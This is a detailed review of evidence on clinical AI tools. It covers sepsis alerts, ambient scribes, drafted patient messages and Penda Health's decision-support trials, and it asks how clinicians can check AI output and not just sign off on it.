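Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after receiving many that were false or unnecessary. It is one cause of under-reliance, because a nurse who has stopped reading alerts will also dismiss correct ones.

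The Michigan figures show why staff might learn to ignore a tool. A nurse who dismissed all 181 alerts per 1,000 admissions would delay treatment for about five patients at most. The other 176 dismissals would do no harm, so the nurse's experience would seem to confirm that the alerts don't matter.

Fatigue can also cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. Suppose staff at Mass General Brigham acted on 90% of alerts at the higher threshold and so treated 16 of the 18 patients found. If the heavier alert load at the lower threshold reduced their response rate to 60%, they would treat only 14 of the 24 patients found. Staff would treat fewer patients at the lower threshold whenever it cut their response rate by more than about 27%.

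These response rates are invented, and there is less direct evidence of alert fatigue than the frequent warnings about it suggest. The Michigan and Boston studies calculated how many alerts staff would face, but did not observe whether the alerts caused fatigue. However, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that Duke University Hospital's previous alerts for deteriorating patients caused significant alarm fatigue and didn't improve outcomes.

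One common remedy is to silence further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this. They found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, though it couldn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues are more worried about silencing. They found that the model ranked a patient who would soon develop sepsis above one who wouldn't 62% of the time without silencing, but only 53% of the time with an eight-hour silence, when chance alone would give 50%. Many patients who develop sepsis have an early false alert, and the silence that follows blocks the later, correct one.

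The 53% probably overstates the danger, because a nurse who examined the patient after the first alert and has been watching them since may not need the second. But if she dismissed the first alert without examining the patient, silencing the next one is dangerous. A hospital can reduce the risk by starting the silent period only after someone records an examination, and by ending it early if the score rises further. Duke's developers at first let staff hide a patient for 12 hours, but removed the option in the next version so that every patient stayed visible.

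### Choosing the recipient and the response

Because of its earlier trouble with alerts, Duke sent those from its new system, Sepsis Watch, to rapid response nurses instead of frontline staff. The system went live in the emergency department in November 2018. The nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, open a list on a tablet or phone and call the emergency physician about each patient who has sepsis or a high risk of it. The physician decides whether to treat. If so, the nurse moves the patient to a treatment list that tracks what is due within three and six hours.

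This last step addressed a problem Duke's clinical leaders had found: patients often got some of the recommended care but missed the later steps. Better prediction couldn't solve this, but the nurse who reviews the list can notice when a repeat blood test is overdue.

Relaying alerts by phone takes time. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, an average of 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria during the pilot and 7 more were at high risk. If each call took five minutes, 21 calls a day would take 105 minutes of nurses' time and the same amount of physicians' time.

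The University of California San Diego (UCSD) sent alerts from its sepsis model, COMPOSER, to the patient's own nurse in the emergency department. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, explain that the alert appears only when someone opens the patient's chart. Nurses do that often, while an emergency doctor with 15 or 20 patients may not. An alert meant to interrupt can therefore work like a passive notice if it goes to someone who rarely opens the chart.

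In the Advance Alert Monitor programme at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, nurses at a remote centre review the charts of patients with high risk scores and contact the hospital's rapid response nurse only when the chart supports the alert. Ward staff see fewer false alerts, but the health system has to pay for the remote nurses, who can't see the patient. With the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), the treating clinician evaluates the alert instead. Nobody has to relay it, but every false alert takes the clinician's time away from patients.

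*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* describes a health system where nobody had to respond to a positive sepsis screen. At UCSD, the nurse chooses from a short list of replies, such as that she will notify the doctor immediately, treatment is already in progress, or she doesn't suspect infection. Replying takes seconds and leaves a record of overrides and the reasons given, but a busy nurse can pick any answer to close the window.

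The required action should normally be an examination or a call, not treatment, because most flagged patients don't have sepsis. At Duke, a patient goes on the treatment list only after the attending physician has reviewed the case and agreed.

A hospital also needs a plan for alerts that nobody answers. UCSD's nurses closed about 6% of alerts without choosing a reply, or about 14 a month. A sensible rule might send an unanswered alert to the nurse in charge after 15 minutes and to the rapid response team after 30, with a named person in each role on every shift. The delay should depend on how early the warning comes. Wong and colleagues compared the timing of the second Epic model's alerts with the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. In the cases the model caught, the median alert came 7.1 hours before that sign at Michigan but only 1.4 hours before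 it at Emory, where waiting an hour would use up most of the warning time.

### What happened to patients

| Programme | Recipient | Study design | Outcome | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch (Duke) | Rapid response nurse, who calls the physician | Account of the launch and pilot | No patient outcomes published by January 2024 | No comparison group |
| Advance Alert Monitor (Kaiser Permanente) | Remote nurses, who screen alerts | Staggered rollout in 19 hospitals | 16% lower risk of death within 30 days of an alert | Hospitals were not randomized, and other care may have improved |
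| TREWS | Treating clinician | Prospective study at five sites, not randomized | Fewer deaths when a clinician confirmed the alert | Confirmed cases may differ from the others |
| COMPOSER (UCSD) | Patient's nurse | Before and after, two emergency departments | Sepsis deaths 1.9 percentage points lower than expected | No comparison group from the same period |

*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits Sepsis Watch with better compliance with recommended care, but the percentages it cites are from before the tool's launch.

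Kaiser Permanente's evaluation, published in 2020, has the strongest design of the four. It compared patients who triggered an alert with similar patients whose scores would have triggered one, at hospitals the programme had not yet reached. An improvement that affected all the hospitals at once is therefore less likely to explain the result. But managers chose the order of the rollout rather than randomising it, and a hospital that was ready to go first may have been improving in other ways.

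The TREWS result, which Boussina and colleagues summarise, is harder to interpret. Clinicians probably confirm an alert fastest when the sepsis is obvious or when they have time to look. Patients with obvious sepsis might do better because doctors already know what to treat, or worse because these patients are sicker. Patients seen on a quiet shift might do better even without an alert. Researchers can adjust for how sick the patients were more easily than for how busy the staff were.

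Boussina and colleagues' own study of COMPOSER covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, 1,152 of them in the five months after the alerts began. In those months, 9.5% of the patients died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier period predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alerts (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%), a difference of 22 deaths. The share who received the full set of recommended treatments was also higher than expected, at 53.4% compared with 48.4%.

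But actual mortality before the alerts was 10.3%, so it fell by only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points of the 1.9-point benefit come from the prediction that mortality would have risen without the alerts. That prediction may be right, because the alerts began in December and patients may be sicker in winter. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

Another possible explanation is that alerts lead staff to test for and treat milder infections, which then count as sepsis and lower the death rate without saving anyone. The study's figures show about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the alerts and 7.9 afterwards, while deaths among them stayed at roughly 0.75 a day. The increase may reflect a busier winter, and patients' recorded severity at the onset of sepsis was no lower than before. Even so, a study that counted deaths among all emergency patients would be more convincing.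 Dutta and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier before-and-after study of the first Epic model, which reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis.

Boussina and colleagues also found that patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse replied that she would notify the doctor, which they offer as a plausible mechanism. This finding is weak evidence, because nurses presumably chose that reply for the patients who looked most infected. The study did not count unnecessary antibiotics in patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

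In a much larger rollout in 2025, Cleveland Clinic expanded its use of a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health, a company that grew out of the TREWS research. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter of an online book for leaders of academic hospitals, reports that across more than 760,000 patient encounters at the clinic, the tool identified 46% more sepsis cases than the older tools, produced a tenth as many false alerts, and sent alerts 5.7 hours before antibiotics.

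A tenfold drop in false alerts would matter a great deal to nurses, but these are the clinic's own figures and none of them measures patient outcomes. The additional cases identified could include milder ones, as at UCSD. The 5.7 hours could mean that the tool recognised sepsis early, or that staff took nearly six hours to act. The chapter attributes the results to careful local testing before the rollout and monitoring afterwards, but a single rollout without a comparison can't show that these caused the results.

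The 2026 evaluations of the second Epic model don't fill this gap. Wong and colleagues did not study outcomes. Dutta's and Tuttle's teams hid the scores from clinicians, so the model could not have affected care.

### Was it the model or the staff?

Each of these programmes gave a hospital both a prediction and staff instructed to respond to it at the same time. Nurses who spend their shifts looking for deteriorating patients might save lives with a much simpler score, or with no score at all. A better model might also help without new staff, by sending fewer false alerts to existing staff.

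A small randomized trial of the first Epic model suggests that the response to an alert matters. According to Boussina and colleagues, patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital in the following 28 days. The alert went to pharmacists as well as clinicians in the emergency department, so someone could help get antibiotics to the patient. The same model did badly at Michigan, so its accuracy probably doesn't explain all of the benefit. But the trial took place at one hospital, where the model may have been more accurate. It also compared having both the alert and the response with having neither, so it can't show how much each contributed.

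The trial of chest X-ray alerts in England supports the same conclusion, since faster reports did not lead to faster scans where trusts lacked scanning capacity. Accuracy still matters, because a nurse who can check 20 patients a day will find more sepsis if the model picks the 20 most likely to have it.

Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning hospitals to one of four arrangements. Half would use the learned model and half a simple score based on vital signs. Within each half, some hospitals would send alerts to the usual ward staff and the others to a dedicated nurse. Comparing these groups would show how much the model and the nurse each add. The trial could also show whether a good model helps more when someone has time to act on its alerts.

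Both scores should flag the same number of patients per day, so that neither group of hospitals has a heavier workload. The researchers should assign the scores to whole hospitals rather than individual patients, because a nurse who learns from the alerts will treat all her patients differently. They should count deaths both among all admitted patients and among those with a sepsis diagnosis, and record antibiotics given to patients who did not need them.

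Even a simple two-group version of such a trial would need about 4,100 sepsis patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis deaths from 11.4% to 9.5%. UCSD's two emergency departments would take nearly three years to see that many. The trial would need more patients still if it assigned whole hospitals to groups instead of individual patients, and even more if it also tested whether the model and the nurse reinforce each other.

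A health system that is replacing one model with another has a cheaper way to test whether the choice of model affects deaths. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study switched from the first Epic model to the second without changing how staff handled alerts. If a system with many hospitals chose the switching dates at random and compared deaths before and after, staff would respond to alerts the same way throughout, and any difference in deaths would be due to the model.

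## Reviewing drafts and advice from language models

A sepsis alert gives a nurse one thing to check, and she can check it by examining the patient. A visit note drafted by a language model may contain dozens of statements about symptoms, medicines, findings and plans, so a model that gets nearly all of them right can still leave a doctor with errors to find every day. Suppose each note contains 40 statements and each statement has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. About a third of notes would then contain at least one error, and a doctor with 20 patients a day would get six or seven such notes.

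The wording of a draft doesn't help a doctor find its errors, because a language model writes a wrong dose as smoothly as a right one. Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no sentence for her to question. If the model leaves out the patient's remark that he has stopped taking his blood thinner, the note still looks complete and reads as if he takes it.

Clinicians can fully check a draft only by comparing it with its source. For a 15-minute consultation, they would have to listen to 15 minutes of recording, which takes longer than writing the note. In practice they check drafts against their memory, and the hospital has to decide which parts need a more thorough check.

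### Visit notes drafted from recordings

Ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note, have now been tested in randomized trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a team led by Paul Lukac at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX, to use Nabla, or to write notes in their usual way. The trial ran for two months from November 2024.

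Physicians using the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to the trade magazine *24x7*. The comparison group cut theirs by 18 seconds, so the scribe itself saved about 23 seconds a note, or about eight minutes over 20 patients. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (Haimovich and Fazel, 2026), a review of AI in routine care, gives the difference as 9.5% and adds that another scribe, DAX, produced no statistically significant saving.

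A second trial, by Afshar and colleagues, found a larger effect. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which all 66 practitioners started without a scribe and received one at staggered dates over 24 weeks. According to Haimovich and Fazel, time spent on notes fell by about 22 minutes a day (95% confidence interval 10 to 33). Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that note quality did not decline. An observational study of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions found that documentation time fell by 16 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, a reduction between those in the two trials. Clinicians in that study mostly chose whether to use the scribe, so adopters may have differed from non-adopters.

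The scribes seem to relieve clinicians more than the time saved would suggest. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, reports that task load in the UCLA trial fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla, on a scale that runs to 400. DAX saved no significant time, yet it reduced how hard the work felt at least as much as Nabla did. In Afshar's trial, exhaustion and disengagement fell, but professional fulfilment did not improve significantly. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* mentions another randomized trial, a crossover between two scribes, in which burnout and note time both fell. Clinicians in such trials know whether they have a scribe, and those who like it may rate their workload lower.

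The trials measured time savings while clinicians checked drafts as much or as little as they chose. If some of the saving came from signing notes after a glance, stricter review would reduce it. In the UCLA trial, an extra half-minute of checking per note would have eliminated Nabla's time saving. A hospital that justifies a scribe by the time it saves should therefore measure the saving again once clinicians follow the hospital's review rules. The result can also depend heavily on which time the hospital counts. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a primary care simulation, documentation fell from 36.3% of the encounter to 11.2%, but the whole encounter, including review and editing, was not significantly shorter.

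### Errors in drafted notes

Physicians in the UCLA trial occasionally reported clinically significant inaccuracies, and there were probably more, since they could report only the errors they noticed. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, 28 of physicians' 33 comments about accuracy were negative, as were 16 of the 21 about completeness. Their comments on the tool's general quality were mostly positive, so a clinician can like a scribe overall and still distrust the details in its notes.

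*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language AI scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), an error that is easy to spot. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. A tired cardiologist could easily miss that line because it reads like an ordinary sentence in a medical note.

Accuracy also varies by patient group. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a comparison of an AI scribe with human scribes in 710 emergency visits. The AI's notes were similar in quality for adults but worse for children. Physicians also typed more and spent longer in the notes with the AI than with human scribes. In another study the review cites, notes written with AI were shorter, which could mean they were more concise or that they left something out.

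Haimovich and Fazel list what a clinician must verify before signing: medications, doses, allergies, negation, laterality (left or right), and the assessment and plan. These are items where one wrong word can change treatment. "No chest pain" and "chest pain" differ by a single word, so a low overall rate of transcription errors says little about harm. A workable review could go as follows:

1. At the end of the visit, say the diagnosis and plan aloud. The patient can then correct them, and the recording contains a clear statement of both.
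2. Before opening the draft, recall the problems the patient raised and anything surprising. Look for those points first, since they are the likeliest way to find an omission.
3. Check each item on Haimovich and Fazel's list, using the medication and allergy lists in the chart and not memory.
4. Delete any examination finding or advice that did not occur.
5. Sign before the next patient if possible, or at least on the same day.

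### Replies to patients' messages

A patient's message is short enough for the doctor to read in full when reviewing a drafted reply, but a safe reply often depends on the chart as well. A patient who asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee may not mention her kidney disease, and a draft that answers only her question can be dangerous even if it is clear and pleasant.

Much of the enthusiasm for drafted replies comes from a study that compared a chatbot's and physicians' answers to 195 questions from a public online forum. Health professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations. Haimovich and Fazel point out that the questions came without a full medical history, that the chatbot's answers were much longer, and that no patients rated them. The study didn't test whether a busy doctor would catch a mistake in a draft.

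*Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (Biro et al., 2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one addressed all four. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without editing them.

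If doctors missed two-thirds of the errors but left only about 40% of the faulty drafts untouched, then in roughly a quarter of cases they edited the draft and still sent the error. They may have fixed the tone or added a greeting. A hospital that counts edits as evidence of review would have counted those messages as reviewed.

The simulation was small, and doctors may notice more when they know the patient. But the finding is consistent with the Qazi trial of planted errors in diagnostic advice.

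Drafts may not save much time either. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, cite a pilot of automatic message drafts in Epic's record system, which found no measurable reduction in workload. They also cite a study in which drafts often needed substantial revision, particularly when they gave patients bad news. A clinic could reasonably switch drafting off for abnormal results and keep it for appointment questions and routine refills.

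For the messages that remain, the order of reading matters:

1. Read the patient's message before the draft, and decide whether it needs a reply, a phone call or an urgent visit.
2. Open the chart and check the facts on which the answer depends, such as recent results, medicines, allergies and pregnancy.
3. Decide on the answer, then read the draft and compare.
4. Check that the reply tells the patient which symptoms should prompt a call, and how soon.
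5. If the draft needs more than small changes, discard it and write a new reply.

A doctor who follows all five steps may save only typing time, which is useful for a long explanation but much less so for a two-line answer.

### A language model in a Brussels hospital's records

Griot and colleagues describe an assistant that the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built into its Epic record system. Doctors had asked above all for easier access to information, so the hospital made a chatbot that they can open inside the patient's chart. The model, Qwen3-235B, runs on the hospital's own server, and patient data stay within its network.

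When a doctor types a question, the software first gives the model the patient's age, sex, allergies, conditions, medicines and immunizations, with the date of each clinical entry. It then provides up to 20 of the hospital's own documents, to a limit of 50,000 characters. The software can also draw on the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation reports and imaging reports from other providers in the region, and search guidelines and medical literature, and the model answers from this material.

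These limits are sensible, but they create omissions that careful reading will not reveal. If an eleventh letter from another hospital describes a bad reaction to an anaesthetic, and nobody entered it in the allergy list, a summary can leave it out even if the model perfectly summarises everything it received. Haimovich and Fazel recommend that summaries identify their source documents and dates. Stating how many documents the software left out would help even more, because a doctor preparing for surgery would then know there is more to read.

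In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with the assistant, and 64% of them used it daily. Summarising, finding information and drafting notes made up over 70% of the interactions. After the hospital opened it to everyone, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months. That is an average of about three a month per user, although Griot and colleagues report that more than half of clinicians used it at least weekly.

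The hospital chose not to measure time savings or clinical outcomes because it first wanted to know whether the system would work and whether doctors would use it. A buyer therefore can't learn from this account whether the assistant improved care. Doctors gave less feedback once the assistant became routine, so Griot and colleagues conclude that a hospital needs automated monitoring as well as reports of mistakes from users. The server cost $400,000, though other projects use it too, and they estimate that a smaller model for this purpose could run on hardware costing under $50,000.

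### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and works without a doctor in the room. In February 2024, Penda added a button to its record system that sent the visit notes to a language model and returned advice.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used this first version, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of these visits. The reviewers found a safety concern in the clinician's first notes in 547 visits, and the tool's advice led to a full or partial correction in only 118 of them (22%). They also judged that 115 responses contained harmful advice,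 and clinicians fully or partly adopted that advice in 67 of those cases (58%).

Clinicians thus seem to have followed bad advice more readily than good. This may be partly because good advice usually requires a change of plan, whereas a clinician can often "adopt" bad advice by doing nothing. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the cases with major safety concerns, they found that most of the model's failures were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. The 58% therefore includes cases that the clinician would have got wrong without the model, so it is not an over-reliance rate.

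The first version gave advice only to clinicians who thought to press the button. Penda made the check automatic in the second version, introduced in January 2025 and described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Each time the clinician finishes a field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to the next, the software sends the record so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

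| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

The clinician writes her own assessment first, so the tool works as a safety net like the one in German breast screening. Penda's staff decided when to run the check by trial and error. They first ran it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to change. They added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing would wait in case an alert was coming. They also had to adjust what counted as red. Missing vital signs stayed red, but alerts for every gap in the patient's history would have required more documentation than the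 clinics could manage.

### The effect on errors, before and after coaching

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians between January 30 and April 18, 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

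| Type of error | Visits with an error, no AI Consult | Visits with an error, AI Consult | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% | 4% |

The first three columns of figures cover March 1 to April 18. One fewer treatment error in every 14 visits is a useful improvement in clinics with 400,000 visits a year, but raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool.

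In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was red. It could calculate this for both groups because the tool also ran in the background for clinicians without access to it. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts were mostly leaving the problems as they were.

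Penda then began coaching its clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic showed them how an alert had improved a patient's care. Managers told clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers', which surprised many, and praised those who did well. Coaches also persuaded clinicians to type their notes during the visit. Some had been typing them after the patient had collected the medicines. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

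The coaching may not explain the whole change, because Penda's engineers also sped up the tool and revised its instructions to the model during the first month. Clinicians with the tool received the coaching and the others received nothing equivalent, so the study measures the combined effect of software, coaching and managers' attention. A clinic that installs the software alone should probably expect results closer to the first month's.

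Clinicians may have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% without it. They could have been practising better medicine, or learning to write records that the model would not mark red.

### Limits of the first Penda study

That second possibility also affects the main result, because the raters saw only the written record. By the end, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. If an alert prompts a clinician to record a question she had already asked, her history-taking will be rated higher although the patient's care is the same. Fuller notes can't easily explain a change of diagnosis or medicine, but they may account for some of the large gain in history-taking.

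The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was only "fair" by the usual standard (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement would tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one, but it makes the error rates uncertain.

Records were better with the tool but took longer. The median time with the clinician was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. For a clinician who sees 25 patients a day, that adds 85 minutes.

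Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered. Their answers may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the prescription they wanted.

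OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded rating limit how much these ties could have influenced the results, but an independent trial would be more persuasive.

### A randomized trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published that trial in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which group each patient was in, then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms,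 needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), a difference that was not statistically significant.

The raw figures slightly favour ordinary care, but the adjusted ones favour the tool. Adjustment was necessary because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 and 585. Still, the adjusted figure of 0.77 is weak evidence of benefit, because the result is based on 196 failures and the adjustment reversed its direction. Agweyu and colleagues conclude only that any benefit is probably modest. They had planned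 the trial to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, which is a very large effect to expect of any software.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, judging 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their response was justified in only 28.4%. Clinicians often under-relied on the advice even though they had to acknowledge the alert. One reason may be that this trial added no incentives to use the tool.

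Other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. It began four days after Korom and colleagues' study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool. Fourteen days is also too short for the effects of some of the most important errors to appear. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her to refer an infant whose heart sounded abnormal, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the child home, the consequences might have taken months to appear.

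Independent reviewers again rated diagnoses, notes and treatment plans as better with the tool, and this time the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents. Correct antibiotic use did not change significantly, so the saving may come from cheaper drugs. Together, the two Penda studies give good evidence that such a tool improves what clinicians write and prescribe, as judged by other doctors, but they do not yet give good evidence that patients recover better.

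### Reviewing diagnostic and treatment advice

Penda's experience suggests a procedure for advice that a clinician reads during the visit:

1. Enter the findings and a provisional plan while the patient is still there. The model can't respond to a symptom that nobody has typed.
2. Read the reason as well as the recommendation, and check it against the patient. A misread abbreviation is easier to spot in the reason.
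3. Check that the advice fits local guidelines and that the clinic has the test or drug. Penda's clinicians lost confidence in the first version when it did not.
4. Change the plan, or record briefly why not, before the patient leaves.
5. Treat the absence of an alert as no information, or very little.

In Korom and colleagues' study, raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the final check of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the final check of treatment was green. The rates for red were much higher, at 46.2% and 68.1%, so the colours are informative, but errors were still too common under green for clinicians to treat it as approval.

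When a clinician types a question into a general chatbot, the model has no record to check, and there is often no written plan. So the clinician has to write down her own answer before she asks.

### What a signature shows

A signature on a draft shows that someone logged in as the clinician accepted the text at a recorded time. It also identifies who must answer for the text, and *Transforming Cardiology with AI* states that the clinician remains fully responsible for what is signed. The signature does not show that the clinician read the whole draft, compared it with the chart or looked for what was missing. Castro (2026), a physician and consultant, makes a similar point in the opinion piece *AI in clinical documentation*, arguing that "clicking 'sign' is not the same as authorship."

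Record systems can log more than the signature, but these logs can more easily show that a doctor didn't review a draft than that she did. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so a doctor who signs a 400-word note 15 seconds after opening it has not read it all. If she signs after three minutes, she may have read it carefully or been doing something else. Edits are equally ambiguous, since doctors in Biro's simulation changed faulty drafts but left the errors in.

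Castro wants hospitals to label AI-generated text, define what review requires, and give no AI recommendation authority without a clinician's explicit, documented attestation. Labels are easy to add. UCLA Health's press release on the scribe trial, *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, discloses that Claude, a language model, helped with the draft and that the researchers and communications staff reviewed and edited it. Attestation for every recommendation is less practical. Penda's tool made more than 8,000 checks a day, and clinicians who had to confirm each one would soon do so without reading it. It makes more sense to require a written reason in the few cases where a clinician leaves a red alert unresolved or acts on advice that is hard to reverse.

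To check whether signed notes are accurate, an institution has to compare a sample of them with the recordings. If the software deletes the recording as soon as the doctor signs, nobody can later determine what the draft left out. Many institutions will want to delete recordings quickly to protect patients' privacy, and Haimovich and Fazel leave the retention period to local rules. Keeping a small random sample for a few weeks, with patients' consent, would be enough for an audit.

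## Helping clinicians check the output

A hospital that wants clinicians to check AI output, not just sign off on it, has to make checking easier. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, sorts aids for checking into two groups. Some get people to weigh the evidence themselves. Others give people information about the system, by explaining its output or showing how certain it is. Hospitals can also train clinicians and give them time to check.

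A good aid helps clinicians reject wrong output without making them reject correct output, and overall accuracy can't show whether it does. Some studies never show clinicians wrong output. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases where the advice was correct, so it can't show whether explanations help clinicians catch errors.

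### Explanations

An explanation should let the clinician judge the tool's reasons as well as its answer. If software diagnoses pneumonia and highlights a patch of healthy lung, the doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea in a study published in 2023. They gave written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Some of the predictions came from a systematically biased model.

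Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The table gives their accuracy with it, as reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points, and adding explanations reduced that loss by about two points, which was not statistically significant. Yet the explanations exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI could be biased by patients' demographics, so many may not have realised what the highlighting meant.

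Language models can explain their reasoning in words, which might be easier to judge. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each in a randomized experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). One group worked alone, and three groups received GPT-4's advice in different formats. The table shows ranges because the results depended on whether the accompanying explanation was right.

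| Format of advice | Advice correct | Radiologists who followed right advice | Radiologists who followed wrong advice | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

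Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify errors. Their figures don't fully support this, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. More of the gain probably came from better advice and from radiologists being more willing to follow it when it was right. An analysis that adjusted for the accuracy of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning. It had no significant benefit in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, but limiting the analysis to those cases also excluded the ones where the format made the most difference.

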